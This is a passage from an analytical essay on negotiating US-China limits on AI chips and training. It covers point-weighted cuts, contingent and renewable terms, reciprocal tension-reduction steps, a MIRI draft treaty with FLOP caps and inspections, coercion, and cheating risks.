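Lewis thought the method had an advantage because it moves the argument over values from between the countries to within each one, where a president can settle it. But a president who ranked American data centres would be deciding which companies might lose theirs, and those companies would probably demand compensation.

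A plan that The Christian Science Monitor published in 1984 reversed the roles, so that the rival assigned the points and the owner chose what to cut. In the example, B would give the customer chips 30 points and the training clusters 70. A would again cut the clusters, losing 5.7 percent by its own measure, while the threat would fall by 10 percent by B's measure. Both A's loss and B's gain are smaller than under Salter's method. The plan would also encourage each side to build weapons that worried the other less, since the other side would give them fewer points. For chips, that might mean building ones that can run models but not train them.

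Both plans let the sides disagree about which chips matter, but neither solves the problem of unequal totals. Both sides still cut by the same percentage, so B remains proportionally as far behind as before.

### Terms that change as the parties learn

Contingent terms let rivals sign a deal even when they disagree about what will happen. Suppose A and B disagree about whether B's factories will make more than a million H100-equivalents in 2028. A puts the chance at 10 percent and B at 60 percent. They could set B's ceiling at 3 million chips and raise it to 5 million if the factories pass that mark. A's expected ceiling is then 3.2 million and B's is 4.2 million, so each thinks it has done well.

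One of them will be disappointed and may want to leave when it finds out. B would also have more reason to build factories, which is what A was worried about. A safer trigger would be one that neither side controls and both can measure, though few facts about chips fit that description.

A limit can also depend on what the rival does. *Time* suggested that the United States set the size of a new missile force by the number of warheads the Soviet Union deployed. American chip controls raise a similar choice between fixed and moving limits, which Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* calls "freeze-in-place" and "sliding scale". If the best chips double in speed every two years, a chip half as fast as today's best will be an eighth as fast as the best chips in four years. A fixed speed limit therefore becomes stricter over time, unlike one set at half the speed of the best chip.

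Rivals can also start without a contract. The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed that one side take a small conciliatory step and invite the other to reciprocate, a strategy he called Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction (GRIT). Each step should be small and reversible enough to be safe but large enough to convince the rival, according to the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013). Osgood advised against demanding a particular response, because a suspicious rival would probably find the demand excessive.

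President Kennedy tried something close to this in June 1963, when he announced a halt to atmospheric nuclear tests. The Soviet Union stopped testing too, and the two governments completed a test ban treaty within about six weeks. In the following months each announced cuts in its production of nuclear weapons material. Bunn (2023), in *Biden Must Heed JFK’s Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers*, says the two sides consulted informally about these cuts but did not negotiate them in detail or verify them. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush withdrew most American short-range nuclear weapons from abroad, and Moscow responded with similar cuts.

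These cases are encouraging, but both came at unusual times. Kennedy spoke months after the Cuban missile crisis frightened both governments, and the Soviet Union was collapsing in 1991. Neither side had to give up much that it still wanted to use.

A might start by giving up 1 percent of its chip stock and double the step each time B matched it. If B failed to match the fourth step, A would have cut 15 percent and B only 7. The steps could also shrink. If each side undervalues the other's last step by 20 percent and matches only the value it sees, the step falls to 41 percent of its original size after four replies. This may be why Osgood wanted the side that moved first to keep going even without an equal response.

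A short renewable deal limits the loss from a mistake. Suppose a government thinks a cap is equally likely to gain it 10 a year or lose it 12. It should refuse a ten-year deal, which would lose it 10 on average. But if one year is enough to find out which is true, it can try the cap for a year and renew for the other nine only if it gains, which would gain it 44 on average. A short deal suits a freeze better than a deep cut, because A can resume buying chips after a year but can't recover 6 million chips it has scrapped.

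Finally, one side can compensate the other with something else, such as minerals or market access. If an equal ceiling leaves A worse off by 20 and B better off by 35, B can offer A concessions that both value at between 20 and 35, and both will be better off. They don't have to agree on what a chip is worth, since each only compares the whole package with no deal. Delivering the concessions in instalments is safer, because a side that has received everything in advance has less reason to keep to the limit.

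Each side has to offer something the other government wants. The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) complained that Washington was offering China chips it didn't want and getting little in return. Many Chinese companies did want them, but Beijing decides what China gives in return. Access to AI models might be a better thing to offer. According to *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026), each government is moving to keep out the other's models, although Chinese researchers use American models through foreign proxies and many American companies rely on Chinese ones. If the two governments could settle their security concerns, both could relax these restrictions without giving up any chips.

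### Which terms can survive a mistake?

Terms can work despite an error about leverage if a side that discovers the error can change course before losing much. Small steps and short renewal periods are the best ways to allow this. Contingent terms also work, but only for errors that the chosen measurement can reveal. Salter's method can work when the sides disagree about which chips matter, but not when they disagree about how much computing power each country has in total.

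A permanent freeze, equal ceiling, fixed ratio or percentage cut can only hide the error. A ceiling of 4 million chips each looks fair on paper, but if A's engineers get three times as much from every chip, B has unknowingly accepted a threefold disadvantage and might leave when it finds out. A one-off payment has the same weakness. Hiding a disagreement can still be useful, as it was in SALT, but the deal then depends on neither side learning something that makes it regret signing.

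### Equal caps for unequal powers

The draft agreement that MIRI researchers published in November 2025 is mainly an equal ceiling on training, set at 10^24 FLOP for new models. It would cap further training of existing models at 10^23 FLOP, because nobody could recall those already released publicly.

The draft would also require owners to keep any group of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents in a monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They could complete a run of 10^22 FLOP, the size at which monitoring of training begins, in about a week, but would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Each country would have 120 days to find and list its groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents.

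The same training caps would apply to the United States and China, although the United States would have to give up much larger runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* acknowledges that this "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". But under the draft agreement, the United States could keep its larger stock of chips and use it to run existing models. The two countries could jointly limit new production to replacements and modest expansion, which would nearly freeze their stocks. The United States would therefore lose its lead in training but could keep much of its lead in serving users, and China might object to that.

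Inspectors from both countries would also have to approve every training run above 10^22 FLOP, so either government could block harmless runs to win a concession elsewhere. Both powers would have to consent to special inspections of suspected sites, so each could refuse an inspection of its own sites. Both powers could still use satellites and spies, and inspectors would have continuous access to declared sites.

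The draft does allow for mistakes about technology. Its technical director could tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both powers approved it. A power that gained more from better methods could refuse to approve it. Before leaving, a country would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable all its larger groups of chips. These conditions make breakout harder, but they also mean that a government unsure of its leverage has to be very confident before it signs.

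Fear of a shared disaster could partly offset that uncertainty. In the earlier race worth 100, A expected 55 (a 70 percent chance of winning, minus costs of 15) and B expected 50, so no division could satisfy both. Suppose both think the race has a 10 percent chance of ending in a catastrophe that leaves nothing to win. A then expects 48 and B expects 43.5, so a deal is possible if it removes the danger. If only A believes in the catastrophe, a deal is still possible, but A gets at most 50. Each government therefore has a reason to appear less worried than it is.

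### Can Washington threaten its way to a deal?

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) argue that China will not agree to slow AI on terms that leave it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten China with "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025), published a year and a half earlier, they called for collaboration as the rational response to Chinese advances. They still seek cooperation in the newer article, but rely partly on pressure to achieve it.

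A difficulty with this appears in the earlier race without the risk of catastrophe, in which A expects 55 and B expects 50. If A threatens to restrict B's chips, and both think this would shift the odds by 15 percentage points in A's favor, then A expects 70 and B expects 35. These still add up to 105, so the threat has improved A's position without making a deal possible.

A threat can make a deal possible if carrying it out would hurt both sides in other ways. If the restrictions also started a trade war that left each side 10 worse off, A would expect 60 and B would expect 25. Any deal that gave A between 60 and 75 would then suit both, but all of these deals leave B in second place. If Goldstein and Salib are right about what China will accept, Washington would have to offer China much better terms than its threat would let it demand.

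It would also have to convince Beijing that the pressure would stop once China agreed, which American politics makes difficult. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* says the November rule on foreign data centres was partly meant to calm public anger over Nvidia's sales to firms suspected of diverting chips to China, and that Congress is likely to push for more controls. This makes a promise to remove controls harder to believe than a threat to tighten them.

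Critics can also object that coercion would confirm Beijing's suspicion that Washington wants to contain China. That suspicion already affects how some people in China see arms control. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), a columnist recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing that the superpowers had taken more than a decade to build towards nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." One remark can't show what China's leaders think, but a threat would give anyone who shares this suspicion another reason to distrust an American proposal.

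The best reply is that China already faces American controls, so a threat tied to an offer might worry it less than restrictions that seem to have no end. To make the offer convincing, Washington could publish the equal terms it would accept and name the controls it would lift in return. China chose not to retaliate at once against the November rule, which suggests it will tolerate some pressure. But Washington had not asked for a limit on AI in exchange, so this is weak evidence of whether pressure could produce one.

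### Would China cheat or use the talks to catch up?

MIRI researchers estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Six months of talks could therefore use up the American lead if Washington stopped work while it negotiated. Both sides could instead keep building until they signed, and then stop on the same day.

After that, an equal cap would let China catch up in training without cheating. Somebody who thinks the American lead keeps the world safe should probably oppose such a cap even if inspections work perfectly. A supporter of the cap could reply that a lead of several months may be worth less than avoiding a race that could end in disaster. The two sides in this argument disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is, and better inspections would not settle that.

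Cheating is a more practical worry, and the Soviet biological weapons programme shows that a government can sign a ban and secretly expand the programme it agreed to ban. China has reason to worry too, because if both countries broke a cap on training, the one with five times as many chips could train a given model up to five times as fast. The MIRI researchers expect each government to assume that the other is hiding chips, so the researchers would not rely on voluntary declarations.

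### Is a treaty out of reach?

The MIRI researchers accept that governments don't yet have the political will for their agreement. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) warn that most institutions, including governments, can't keep up with AI. Slow talks are a serious problem when the technology under negotiation changes every few months. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) has a similarly pessimistic title, though its full headline adds "Don't count them out either."

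There are some reasons for hope. Goldstein and Salib note that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all called for slower development, so American companies might resist a limit less than before. The MIRI draft describes a gradual route. The two governments would start with a joint declaration, which could include a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on targets like power grids and hospitals. They would then set up secure communication channels, tell each other where their data centres are and give notice of large training runs before negotiating limits. The incident channel agreed in September resembles one of these early measures.

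The early measures don't require the two sides to agree about leverage, which makes them easier to accept but also means they restrain very little. The 1963 test ban went further. It banned nuclear tests in the air, under water and in space, but allowed them underground because they were hard to detect there, and both superpowers kept testing that way for decades. A first AI treaty might similarly limit large new data centres but not research. Developers would then probably put more effort into getting better results from the chips they already had.
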